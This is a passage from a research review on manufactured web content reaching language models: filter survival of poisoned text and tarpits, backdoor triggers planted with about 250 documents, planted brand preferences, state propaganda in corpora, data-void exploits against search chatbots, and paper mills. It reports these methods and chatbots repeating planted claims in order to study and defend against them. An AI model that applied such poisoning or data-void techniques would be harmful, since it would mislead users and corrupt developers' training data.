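| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 1.2% | 84.8% | 79.6% |

DCLM rejected Poison Fountain's text, FineWeb rejected most of it, and C4 rejected half, but the rejections by DCLM and FineWeb were not specific to Poison Fountain. DCLM also rejected nearly everything else, including 98.8% of the pages that FineWeb's developers had accepted. FineWeb removed a larger share of genuine technical documentation than of Poison Fountain's prose. A single rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. Manuals are full of numbers and symbols, so the rule removes both genuine and fake ones.

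Comparing Poison Fountain's prose with unfiltered pages can also mislead, because only 28% of the raw crawl was in English. The prose did better than the raw crawl as a whole under both FineWeb and C4. But among raw pages that passed the language filter, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. Poison Fountain's prose did worse than these pages under FineWeb and about as well under C4.

FineWeb's filters may even have raised the share of defective documents. Of the 158 prose documents the team had read, 69.6% were defective. The filters kept 27 of the 158, and 23 of those (85%) were defective. With so few documents the rise could be chance, but there is no sign that the filters were more likely to remove defective documents than sound ones.

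### Page format and tarpits

The filters do much better against tarpits. Iocaine doesn't generate articles, and FineWeb's extraction software found none in 1,999 of the 2,000 Iocaine pages. Nepenthes pages passed most of the tests based on simple word counts because their word frequencies came from real prose, but each pipeline removed nearly all of them at some later step.

This success depends heavily on how the pages are laid out. FineWeb kept 69.1% of the archived pages from a blogger's home-made tarpit that the researchers found online, and C4 kept 63.6%. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the format of its pages, filled it with meaningless text from their own Markov chain, and changed one property of the format at a time. The share of pages that survived FineWeb ranged from zero to 91.9%. Changes that greatly affected survival in one pipeline often made no difference in another.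 A curator whose filters remove Nepenthes pages therefore cannot assume that they will remove pages from other tarpits.

Learned quality classifiers do not reliably catch manufactured content. Applied directly to documents, DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's prose above the threshold for keeping a page, but only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. It would also have kept 89.7% of Iocaine's lists of titles and links. None of those pages entered the rebuilt DCLM corpus, because simpler filters had removed them before the classifier ran.

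Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, is a better defence against this kind of nonsense because meaningless text is hard to predict. With the HTML removed, only about 1% of Nepenthes pages passed a perplexity filter, which the published pipelines leave out. The filter doesn't work against Poison Fountain, because false statements in conventional sentences are easy to predict. Poison Fountain's prose had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for real web text.

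### From the archive to a released corpus

These survival rates apply to pages that a crawler has already collected. To find out whether crawlers collect such pages, Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit for addresses where people said they were running these tools and found eight. They downloaded every page from these addresses that Common Crawl had stored between January and June 2026. Three of the eight addresses had tool output in the archive, with 564 distinct documents in total: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain.

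The tools' developers ran all three addresses themselves, so the count is weak evidence about ordinary site owners who install them. The researchers also left out another 4,353 documents in Common Crawl, from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post had mentioned those sites. Even with these included, the total is tiny next to the roughly two billion pages in one monthly crawl.

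Duplicate removal can work well against a generator that reuses pages. The blogger's tarpit served a small stock of pages under many addresses, so 179 captures contained only 55 different documents. Poison Fountain, however, generates new text each time, and its 14 captures were 14 different documents.

The researchers scanned two monthly crawls in the released FineWeb corpus, more than 443 million documents, and found one page from the Nepenthes maze. The page describes a contest between the Red Sox and the Dutch as "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with 98.5% confidence. The rebuilt FineWeb pipeline keeps 3.0% of archived maze pages. At that rate, about one of the 34 maze pages captured in that crawl should survive filtering. One page can't confirm the rate, but the match is some evidence that the rebuilt pipeline behaves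 like the original.

Zhang and colleagues found Poison Fountain documents by looking up the address in the crawl records. Searching for errors from known poisoned documents failed, because every error they had confirmed by hand appeared exactly once in 2,000 documents. The strings that did recur were real function names and standard licence text, which also occur in legitimate code.

### Propaganda sites in the archive

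DFRLab audited Common Crawl for sites linked to state propaganda. In November 2024 the whole archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site, and a year later it held about 40,000. The site publishes a sitemap, a directory of its pages that crawlers can follow, and DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software had probably begun to rank the site more highly. The number of pages on the site grew even faster than the number in the archive.

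The only filter these 40,000 pages had passed was the crawler's choice of addresses. DFRLab expects them to skew future models' answers about Russian foreign policy, but the audit does not establish how many entered a corpus or how much text it takes to change a model's answers. Pravda pages consist largely of ordinary news prose copied from elsewhere, so there is no obvious reason a filter based on form would reject them.

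The Glassbridge network was much less successful at getting its articles into Common Crawl. Its operators are Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media content under other names. Common Crawl has stored many of their pages, but the articles appear only when a browser runs JavaScript, so the archived copies don't include them. DFRLab checked several and found no article text. The same obstacle keeps advertisements out of the archive. It could disappear if the firms redesigned their sites or a developer used a crawler that runs scripts.

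DFRLab looked for traces in a finished model by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continued with the rest. The model completed a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also reproduced a press release from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN. Glassbridge domains host releases of this kind, but wire services also copy them widely, so the model may have learned this one from another site.

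DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any pages from RRN, a site belonging to the long-running Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of them during 2023. Meta may have filtered the pages out, but some could also have been in the training data. Models tend to reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data, so this method can miss a page that appeared only once or twice.

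The audit could not test Pravda in this way, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda pages are newer. DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data has "already been compromised". That conclusion is reasonable for state media and press releases, but for propaganda sites built for crawlers, the evidence so far shows only that their pages are in the archive.

### What a quality filter measures

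The word "quality" can lead curators to expect more from these filters than they can deliver. In the first version of Dolma, the step named "quality filter" removed documents in which more than half the lines lacked closing punctuation. *Dolma* concedes in a footnote that the term "does not appropriately describe the outcome of filtering a dataset".

Newer, more sophisticated classifiers also learn from examples of style. *Olmo 3* describes a classifier trained much like DCLM's, with conversations between people and chatbots added to the examples of good text. Nobody labelled the examples true or false, so the classifier could not learn that distinction from them.

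Poison that other researchers have shown to work passes the filters about as easily as clean text. Zhang and colleagues ran the training examples from three published attacks through the filters, each alongside a clean version of the same text. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned version survived more often.

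Duplicate removal can keep a copy and discard the original. *Olmo 3* reports that Dolma 3's developers kept only the document Common Crawl had visited most recently from each group of near-duplicates they found. If a Pravda site reposts a newspaper's article with a different footer, and Common Crawl visits the repost last, this rule keeps the repost and removes the newspaper's page.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web text into cleaner prose before training, but this has a similar weakness. Graf and colleagues tested rephrasing on pages that contained planted text and had already passed every filter. Passages of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company is better than its rival survived in 65.3%.

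Language models fell well short of human readers at checking content when Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the readers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the humans was 0.92, while the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. The models missed broken logic and misused functions more often than false facts. None of the six was among the strongest available, and a better model might do much better, but running it over billions of pages would be expensive. For now, more practical proposals include treating user comments separately from the rest of a page and comparing successive crawls of the page.

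All these measurements come from public pipelines, one used by Graf and colleagues and four by Zhang and colleagues. No company has opened its own pipeline to this kind of test. If a laboratory runs code before training on it, for instance, Poison Fountain's 93.6% would be far too high for that laboratory's corpus. A company could run Poison Fountain's output through its own filters and publish the share that survives, which would show how its pipeline performs without revealing how the filters work.

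## How much manufactured text it takes to change a model's answers

A page that gets past every filter may still have no effect on what a model tells its users. How much text it takes depends on what the text is meant to do. A saboteur might plant text that trains a model to produce nonsense whenever someone types a secret phrase. A weedkiller company might try to make the model favour its brand over a rival's in every conversation about lawns, or it might publish one page and wait for a chatbot to look it up. Researchers have tested all of these, and the amounts range from a single page to many thousands of passages, so a figure from one kind of experiment can't be assumed to hold for another.

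### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption planting a backdoor becomes less practical as models grow.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested a fixed number of documents instead. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on amounts of text proportional to model size. The text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which random tokens followed the trigger. They had each trained model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger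 raised the perplexity of the output. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack worked just as well on the largest model, even though the share was more than twenty times smaller. One probable reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

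The same pattern appeared in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished chatbot to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

This means that developers can't rely on size to protect their models. But it doesn't mean that 250 web pages could convince a model that ten times the correct dose of weedkiller is safe. A trigger is deliberately a phrase that ordinary text doesn't contain, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the poisoned documents. Other pages about weedkiller would contradict the ones that gave a wrong dose. Producing gibberish on cue also requires no knowledge of any subject. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex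 behaviours need more data.

They also did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The researchers say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

Graf and colleagues combined the 250-document figure with their estimates of how often planted comments reach a corpus, and concluded that an attacker would have to comment on between 100,000 and a million pages. That range probably understates the difficulty, because the poisoned documents in the trigger experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, far longer than the planted comments.

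If a company invents a product name, no other pages mention it, so the company's text about it has no competition. This makes the name more like a trigger than an established topic. A few hundred pages might be enough to teach a model about it, though these experiments didn't test that.

### Shifted preferences

Graf and colleagues ran training experiments that came closer to what the weedkiller company would want. They chose three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote short questions with answers that favoured one company and cited reasons such as safety or cost. They mixed 40 of these into web text from Dolma 3, repeating them until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens. They then trained models of five sizes from scratch on the mixtures.

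The researchers measured a model's preference with 20 further questions about each pair. They checked whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer praising the favoured company or to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, compared with a clean model of the same size. The last column shows the result after instruction tuning, a form of post-training on example conversations.

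| Parameters | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted | 0.1% planted, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, a small share of planted text had a large effect. In the largest model, a 0.1% share raised the score from 52.5% to 71.5%, and a 0.001% share still raised it by 11.2 points.

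A rough comparison within the table suggests that, for preferences too, the absolute amount of planted text matters more than its share of the training data, until the shift reaches a ceiling of about 20 points. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same percentage means much more text for a larger model. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% trained on similar amounts of planted text, 260,000 and 284,000 tokens, and their scores moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much planted text, the same two models moved by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The shifts are close in both comparisons, even though the shares differ by a factor of ten.

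A preference is still much harder to plant than a trigger. The lowest dose for the 1.3-billion-parameter model was about 520,000 tokens, or perhaps 10,000 short comments, and it only tilted the model's preference. The 250 documents that made a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish every time the trigger appeared contained less text.

Instruction tuning removed most of the tilt, leaving 2.6 of the 19.0 points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The three doses left 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points, so the remaining tilt no longer followed the amount of planted text. With only 20 test questions per pair, differences this small could be noise. The wording of the planted text also mattered. When the researchers removed the labels that marked questions and answers, the 1.3-billion-parameter model moved by 18.2 points before tuning and by −0.3 after it.

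After post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. This doesn't establish that post-training solves the problem, because the largest model tested has about a twenty-fifth as many parameters as the biggest Olmo 3 model, and commercial models may be larger still. The test also compared the probabilities of prepared answers rather than examining what the model would write in a conversation. Tuning might have erased the preference, or it might have changed the model's style so much that this test no longer detects it.

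### Chinese state media as a test case

The best evidence on how a large body of one-sided text affects models comes from state newspapers, although they are not manufactured content. The six studies Waight and colleagues ran on this effect differ a good deal in what they can prove.

In CulturaX, 1.64% of Chinese-language documents match state-coordinated media. Among those that mention political leaders or institutions, the share is higher, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. The documents that teach a model about the Communist Party's Central Committee therefore include a much larger share of matches than the corpus as a whole.

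A list of official websites would miss most of this text, because only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted only pages on state outlets' own sites and found that they made up 0.2% of the Chinese text in FineWeb2. This roughly matches the other result, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%, although the corpora and the lists of sites differ. State outlets' own sites can supply a far larger share in languages with little text online, such as 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur ones.

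To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, on three sets of Chinese documents. These were news articles scripted by the government, other articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, and random web text from CulturaX. They then instruction-tuned each version in English and asked it 144 political questions in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. For the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles, it judged the new answer more favourable nearly 80% of the time, compared with about half the time if the training had no effect.

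In this experiment, the researchers controlled what the model trained on. All three training sets made its answers more favourable, so some of the shift comes from Chinese text in general, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied that China was an autocracy, while the version trained on random web text still said it was.

The shift survived instruction tuning, while most of the shift in the brand experiment did not. Differences in design could explain this. Graf and colleagues scattered their planted text thinly throughout training. Waight and colleagues gave their model extra training on the new documents alone, and this came late, when examples tend to have more influence. The model had also been trained on little earlier Chinese text that could offset the new documents. The researchers say they don't know how closely this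 setup resembles the way companies train commercial models.

Their evidence on commercial models is less direct. Some models completed distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media 3% to almost 10% of the time, which suggests the text was in their training data. The researchers also put the same questions to chatbots in Chinese and English. When nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%. Answers to real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party showed the same tendency when a model judged them.

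These comparisons show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason, because the researchers couldn't remove state media from a commercial model's training data and repeat the comparisons. Chinese-language text might favour the government for other reasons, including the censorship of critical writing.

The last study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, models were more likely to answer favourably about the government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and these countries differ from others in many ways that could affect what is online. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive and argue that state influence on training data is the explanation that best fits all six. That seems reasonable, but the size of the effect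 in a commercial model remains unknown.

### Retrieved claims and data voids

In training, a planted page usually competes with everything else on its subject. A chatbot that searches the web draws on only a few pages, and sometimes a planted page has no competition for a place among them. This happens when a question falls into a data void, where almost nothing has been published on the subject. For example, if someone asks about an ingredient that only one company has ever mentioned, the search will probably return that company's page. A new page about getting clover out of a lawn, by contrast, must outrank thousands of established ones.

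Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed the idea for search engines, before chatbots used them. They described five kinds of void, which Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, apply to chatbots:

- **Breaking news**, when people search before reliable reports exist. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups appeared online before official information did.
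- **New terms** that someone coins and then encourages others to look up.
- **Outdated terms** that reputable writers have stopped using but other people still search for.
- **Fragmented concepts**, where two phrases for the same thing lead to different sets of pages.
- **Problematic queries**, such as questions with a conspiracy theory built in, which reputable sites rarely address in those words.

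A chatbot can make a data void harder to notice. A results page full of obscure blogs gives readers a reason to be suspicious, but a chatbot may turn the same blogs into a confidently worded paragraph.

A page can strongly affect a model's answer once the system retrieves it. Li, Haider and colleagues had models answer questions about territorial disputes using articles from a country's state media. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and therefore aimed at foreigners. Because the researchers chose the articles, the study measures how much a retrieved page influences an answer, not how likely a search engine is to return it.

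### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known figure on retrieved propaganda comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. A few weeks later, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers supported false claims.

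| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 claims, each in three styles | 13 prompts, repeated from two countries |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers linking to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The prompts are one obvious difference. NewsGuard asked about each claim as an innocent user, as someone who assumed it was true, and as a "malign actor" trying to generate misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. It did not publish separate results for the three styles. Of the 151 answers that repeated a claim, anywhere from none to 150 could have come from malign prompts, so the failure rate for the other two styles together could be anything from almost zero to about 50%. The published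 total doesn't show how often ordinary users get false answers to honest questions.

Alyukov and colleagues used 13 prompts. They took five from NewsGuard, and wrote three about claims that reputable media had widely debunked and five about details so obscure that nobody had debunked them. The full list is public, unlike NewsGuard's. The researchers put each prompt to every chatbot eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern, so most of the 416 answers are repeats rather than independent tests. With so few prompts, a different set of 13 claims could have given a noticeably different rate.

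Differences in coding explain only a small part of the gap. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a caveat, whereas Alyukov and colleagues required the chatbot to confirm the claim. Of the answers in their sample that cited Pravda sites without supporting the claim, about ten presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting all of these as failures would raise the 5% to roughly 7.5%. Some answers without Pravda links may also have been ambiguous, but 7.5% is still far below NewsGuard's figure of a third. Differences in the chatbots and claims tested probably account for much of the rest, and developers may have reacted to the publicity in the weeks between the two tests.

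The two audits had much closer results on how often chatbots link to the network. NewsGuard found links to false Pravda stories in 56 of 450 answers, and Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda sites in 34 of 416. Their results differ more on what chatbots do with the sites. In NewsGuard's test, six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise of the question "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although the app had never been available in Ukraine. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, but just one of the other 30 told the user that the Pravda site itself was a source of disinformation.

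Neither figure measures how much the network has influenced chatbots. The network reposts other outlets' claims, so a chatbot can repeat one of these claims without having used a Pravda page, and NewsGuard's main figure includes such answers.

Alyukov and colleagues base their argument for data voids on which prompts produced the 34 links. Twenty came from their own obscure prompts and 14 from NewsGuard's, which they also consider highly specific. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers reason that successful grooming would have led to links across all kinds of prompts. This is good evidence that competition from reliable pages keeps Pravda out of search-based answers, but they did not measure how many reliable pages existed for each prompt. The links are also of little use for judging the effect on training, because a model could repeat a claim it learned in training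 without citing anything.

The grooming and data-void explanations also conflict less than the debate suggests. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them. Similarly, a Lawfare commentary on another Russian operation, Storm-1516, argues that once fringe outlets have repeated a story's specific terms often enough, chatbots that search for those terms find the story.

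*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual European model, cites NewsGuard's figure as one reason for filtering Russian-language text more strictly and excluding domains under EU sanctions, among which it includes the Pravda network. Removing those domains has little downside and would be sensible even if the true rate were 5%. The figure is a weaker argument for filtering Russian text more strictly in general, because it comes from chatbots' answers to hand-picked prompts and not from an analysis of training data.

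### Audits of other state sources

In an audit that looked beyond Pravda, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine, written in five languages. Nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. This rate isn't comparable with the 8% and 12% above, because ISD counted official government channels and broadcasters such as RT and Sputnik, as well as outlets with looser links to the state. Some of those citations may be appropriate, since a chatbot explaining Russia's position in peace talks has a good reason to cite the Russian government, provided the user can see the source.

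The problem persisted in mid-2026. In July, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews that chatbots including Google's Gemini had cited an outlet under EU sanctions. One of the claims involved was that Ukraine used the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. Examples like this show that safeguards can fail on a claim that almost any reader would question, but not how often they fail.

### Making a void on purpose

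Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, showed that a person can create a data void deliberately. In early 2024, her team invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by screens. The team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. By that April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini was attributing it to blue light.

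The papers were obviously fake. One stated that it was entirely made up, and the lead author's name meant roughly "lying loser". In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. A peer-reviewed journal article nevertheless cited the work, which its authors apparently hadn't read, and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. This gave chatbots a much more respectable source than the original four.

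Some users were told about bixonimania without knowing its name. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, which are real conditions with a real literature. They mentioned the invented disease only after she had ruled these out and brought up screens, which narrowed the conversation to a question that nothing else answered.

Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment as a lesson in how training data from Common Crawl shapes a model. The first answers more likely came through retrieval, because they appeared within a few months of the posts, and developers usually need longer than that to collect a corpus, train a model and release it. The experiment shows that four documents can be enough, but it had no comparison group and did not measure a success rate.

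Guerra and colleagues constructed 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. Material from the planted page appeared in 31% of responses. In nearly all of these, the chatbot both used the content and linked to the page. Only 26.8% of the responses that used or cited planted content warned the user about it.

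The success rate depended heavily on the site that hosted the page. It was 42.3% on sites with medium or high visibility to search engines, so pages on new sites that search engines had to discover on their own must have done much worse than the 31% average. The study found no large effect from the choice of chatbot or from the user sounding sceptical.

These rates apply only to people who ask about the planted term. The researchers assumed that something, perhaps a post in a parents' forum, had already led the user to search for it. In their example, a parent asks whether a supplement named "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. The experiment doesn't cover someone who asks which supplements are safe for children, and there a single page would have to compete with a great deal of established medical advice. One page can be enough to supply an answer, but the publisher also has to get people to ask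 about the term.

Voids can close. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, and searches for it return articles explaining the hoax. Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines work with reputable news organisations to fill voids in advance, which could help with foreseeable topics but not with newly invented words. Their other proposal is more promising for those words. A search engine that finds few reliable results could attach a warning to the query and pass it on to the chatbot. Search engines already show people such warnings, though inconsistently, and little is known about whether chatbots receive them.

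## Paper mills and fake records in scholarly indexes

A mention in a peer-reviewed journal made bixonimania look more respectable. Journals lend credibility to what they print, and some businesses sell places in them to customers who want a line on a CV and a count in a citation index. Few of these customers expect anyone to read the article, so much of this output is content manufactured for scholarly databases to index. It can also reach language models, since corpora such as Dolma 3 include academic PDFs. Publishers and volunteer investigators have searched for it for years, and some have measured their methods' error rates.

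### How a paper mill works

A paper mill mass-produces low-quality or fabricated research articles and sells authorship of them. Employers who count publications create the demand. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Beijing's health authorities, which require a fixed number of first-author articles before they promote a hospital doctor. According to *How to fight fake papers*, the price of authorship depends on the journal and the position in the author list, with first and last author costing the most.

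A mill may need help from inside the journal to get the article accepted. In 2022 a mill in Guangzhou wrote to Bernhard Sabel, who edited a biomedical journal, and offered to pay for fast publication. The offer for each article was $1,000 times the journal's impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year. For a journal with an impact factor of 2.36, that came to $2,360. The mill also promised to cite the journal in its other papers, which would raise the impact factor.

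Sabel kept the conversation going. The mill said it had 100 full-time employees and more than 300 freelancers, handled over 100 manuscripts a month, and could suggest friendly reviewers. It had reason to exaggerate these figures, but it also sent Sabel 98 articles it said it had placed, and his team's warning signs flagged 96 of them.

Brokers connect mills and their customers with journals. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes one called ARDA, whose website lists journals in which it guarantees publication. Archived copies of the site showed 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. One listed journal covers HIV/AIDS care but had published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

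ARDA changed its list as indexes dropped journals. Scopus, a large citation database, later dropped 13 (33%) of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals that ARDA listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered. Many universities credit only indexed articles, so a dropped journal loses its appeal to customers. In May 2021 ARDA removed a group of dropped journals from its site and then added new ones, so the trade moved to other journals.

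### Editors with too many retractions

*PLOS ONE*, an open-access journal, names the editor who handled each article, so Richardson and colleagues could look for editors who might be working with mills. The journal had published 276,956 articles by November 2023 and retracted 702, or about one in 400. The researchers calculated how many retractions to expect by chance for each editor, allowing for yearly changes in the retraction rate, and flagged editors whose actual number was improbably high.

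Suppose an editor accepted 100 articles, each with a 1 in 400 chance of being retracted. The expected number of retractions is 0.25, and the chance of five or more is about six in a million. Even among the journal's 18,329 editors, luck alone would probably not produce one such record.

The researchers ran the same test on articles with comments on PubPeer, a site where readers discuss problems in published papers. They also looked for authors whose papers went to flagged editors unusually often. With these tests together, they identified 45 editors, who made up 0.25% of all editors and had handled 1.3% of the articles but 30.2% of the retracted ones. More than half of the 45 had also written articles that *PLOS ONE* retracted. The editors in one group, active between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another.

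The 30.2% is high partly because the method selects editors with many retractions. A journal that suspects an editor may also recheck everything that person accepted, which would raise the figure further. Even so, the percentages imply that the journal has retracted about 6% of the articles these 45 people accepted, and less than 0.2% of the articles other editors accepted.

They also imply that 94% of the articles the 45 editors accepted have not been retracted. Some of those may be fraudulent too, but an index that dropped every article these editors accepted would lose about 16 unretracted articles for each retracted one. An editor's record is therefore a good reason to check an article, but not enough to justify deleting it.

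Fast acceptance was a weaker sign. The researchers flagged 88 editors for accepting unusually many articles within 30 days, but found few authors who favoured those editors. *PLOS ONE* had once encouraged its editors to work fast, so a quick decision could mean that an editor was following instructions.

### Reused images

Mills often use the same image to illustrate different experiments. Richardson and colleagues collected reports of this from PubPeer, linked every pair of articles that shared an image, and kept only connected groups of at least 30 articles. This left 2,213 articles with 4,188 links between them.

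They identified clusters of closely linked articles within these groups. In nearly every cluster, the articles appeared around the same time and with the same few publishers, far more often than chance would explain. One would expect this if a mill illustrates a whole batch of papers from one bank of images and can get them into particular journals. Because the researchers kept only large groups, the result doesn't show how many fake papers come from batches.

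A shared image is good evidence however old the paper is. But the method needs a second copy to compare, so it would miss a mill that generates a new image for every article. Finding the evidence also doesn't ensure a correction, as journals had retracted only 34.1% of the articles in the network.

Fraud also seems to be growing faster than the efforts to correct it. Richardson and colleagues compiled 32,786 suspected mill articles from experts' lists and found that the annual number doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted articles and every 15 years for all scientific articles. The researchers acknowledge that part of the increase in suspected mill articles could come from investigators looking harder. They project that journals will eventually retract only about a quarter of these articles.

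### Tortured phrases

Some mills copy genuine papers and run them through paraphrasing software to get past plagiarism checks. The software swaps words for synonyms without recognising technical terms. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, called the results "tortured phrases" and gave examples such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "subterranean insect province" for ant colony.

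The phrases were most common in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal. Cabanac and colleagues also found that the journal's median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days for the volumes of 2018 to 2020 to 25 days for those of early 2021. One block of 30 papers had the same submission, revision and acceptance dates, to within a day, although the papers belonged to three special issues and the journal's regular contents.

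Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener now searches about 130 million articles for known tortured phrases. In early 2025 its list had 6,545 entries, according to Clausse, Badalova and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences*. The screener had flagged more than 18,000 articles with at least five different phrases, and journals had retracted about 2,900 of them. The threshold is five because a single match is often innocent. The screener's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector* page lists articles with five phrases or one unmistakable one, which make up only 3% of articles with any match.

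False alarms are more common in fields with looser vocabulary. Clausse and colleagues at first took "internal war" for a tortured version of "civil war", but social scientists use both terms. They also searched a social science repository for abbreviations that didn't match the words they stood for. The software flagged 9,322, and most of the 5,048 they had checked by hand were false alarms. One was the National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS), whose initials follow its French name. Articles about tortured phrases can also cause false alarms. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) quotes so many that its author expected the screener to flag it.

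Searching for tortured phrases is becoming less effective because mills now have better software. People add new phrases to the list by hand, but a language model can reword a paper without producing any. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes a network of preprints made by rewording legitimate research in this way, apparently to inflate citation counts. Tortured phrases will remain useful for finding older mill papers, many of which are already in training corpora.

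### Scoring rules and classifiers

If a paper's wording raises no suspicion, an investigator can look at who wrote it. Sabel and colleagues devised a rule that adds a point for each of four features: a private email address, a hospital affiliation, a country with many paper-mill retractions, and an institution that publishes little. It subtracts points for a very prolific institution or an unusual number of authors, and flags any paper with more than two points. The rule caught 94% of 400 known fakes but also flagged 11.5% of 400 papers presumed genuine.

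When the researchers applied it to 1,000 biomedical papers from 2023, it flagged 16.3%. To estimate the true share of fakes, *p*, they allowed for both kinds of error:

0.163 = 0.94*p* + 0.115(1 − *p*)

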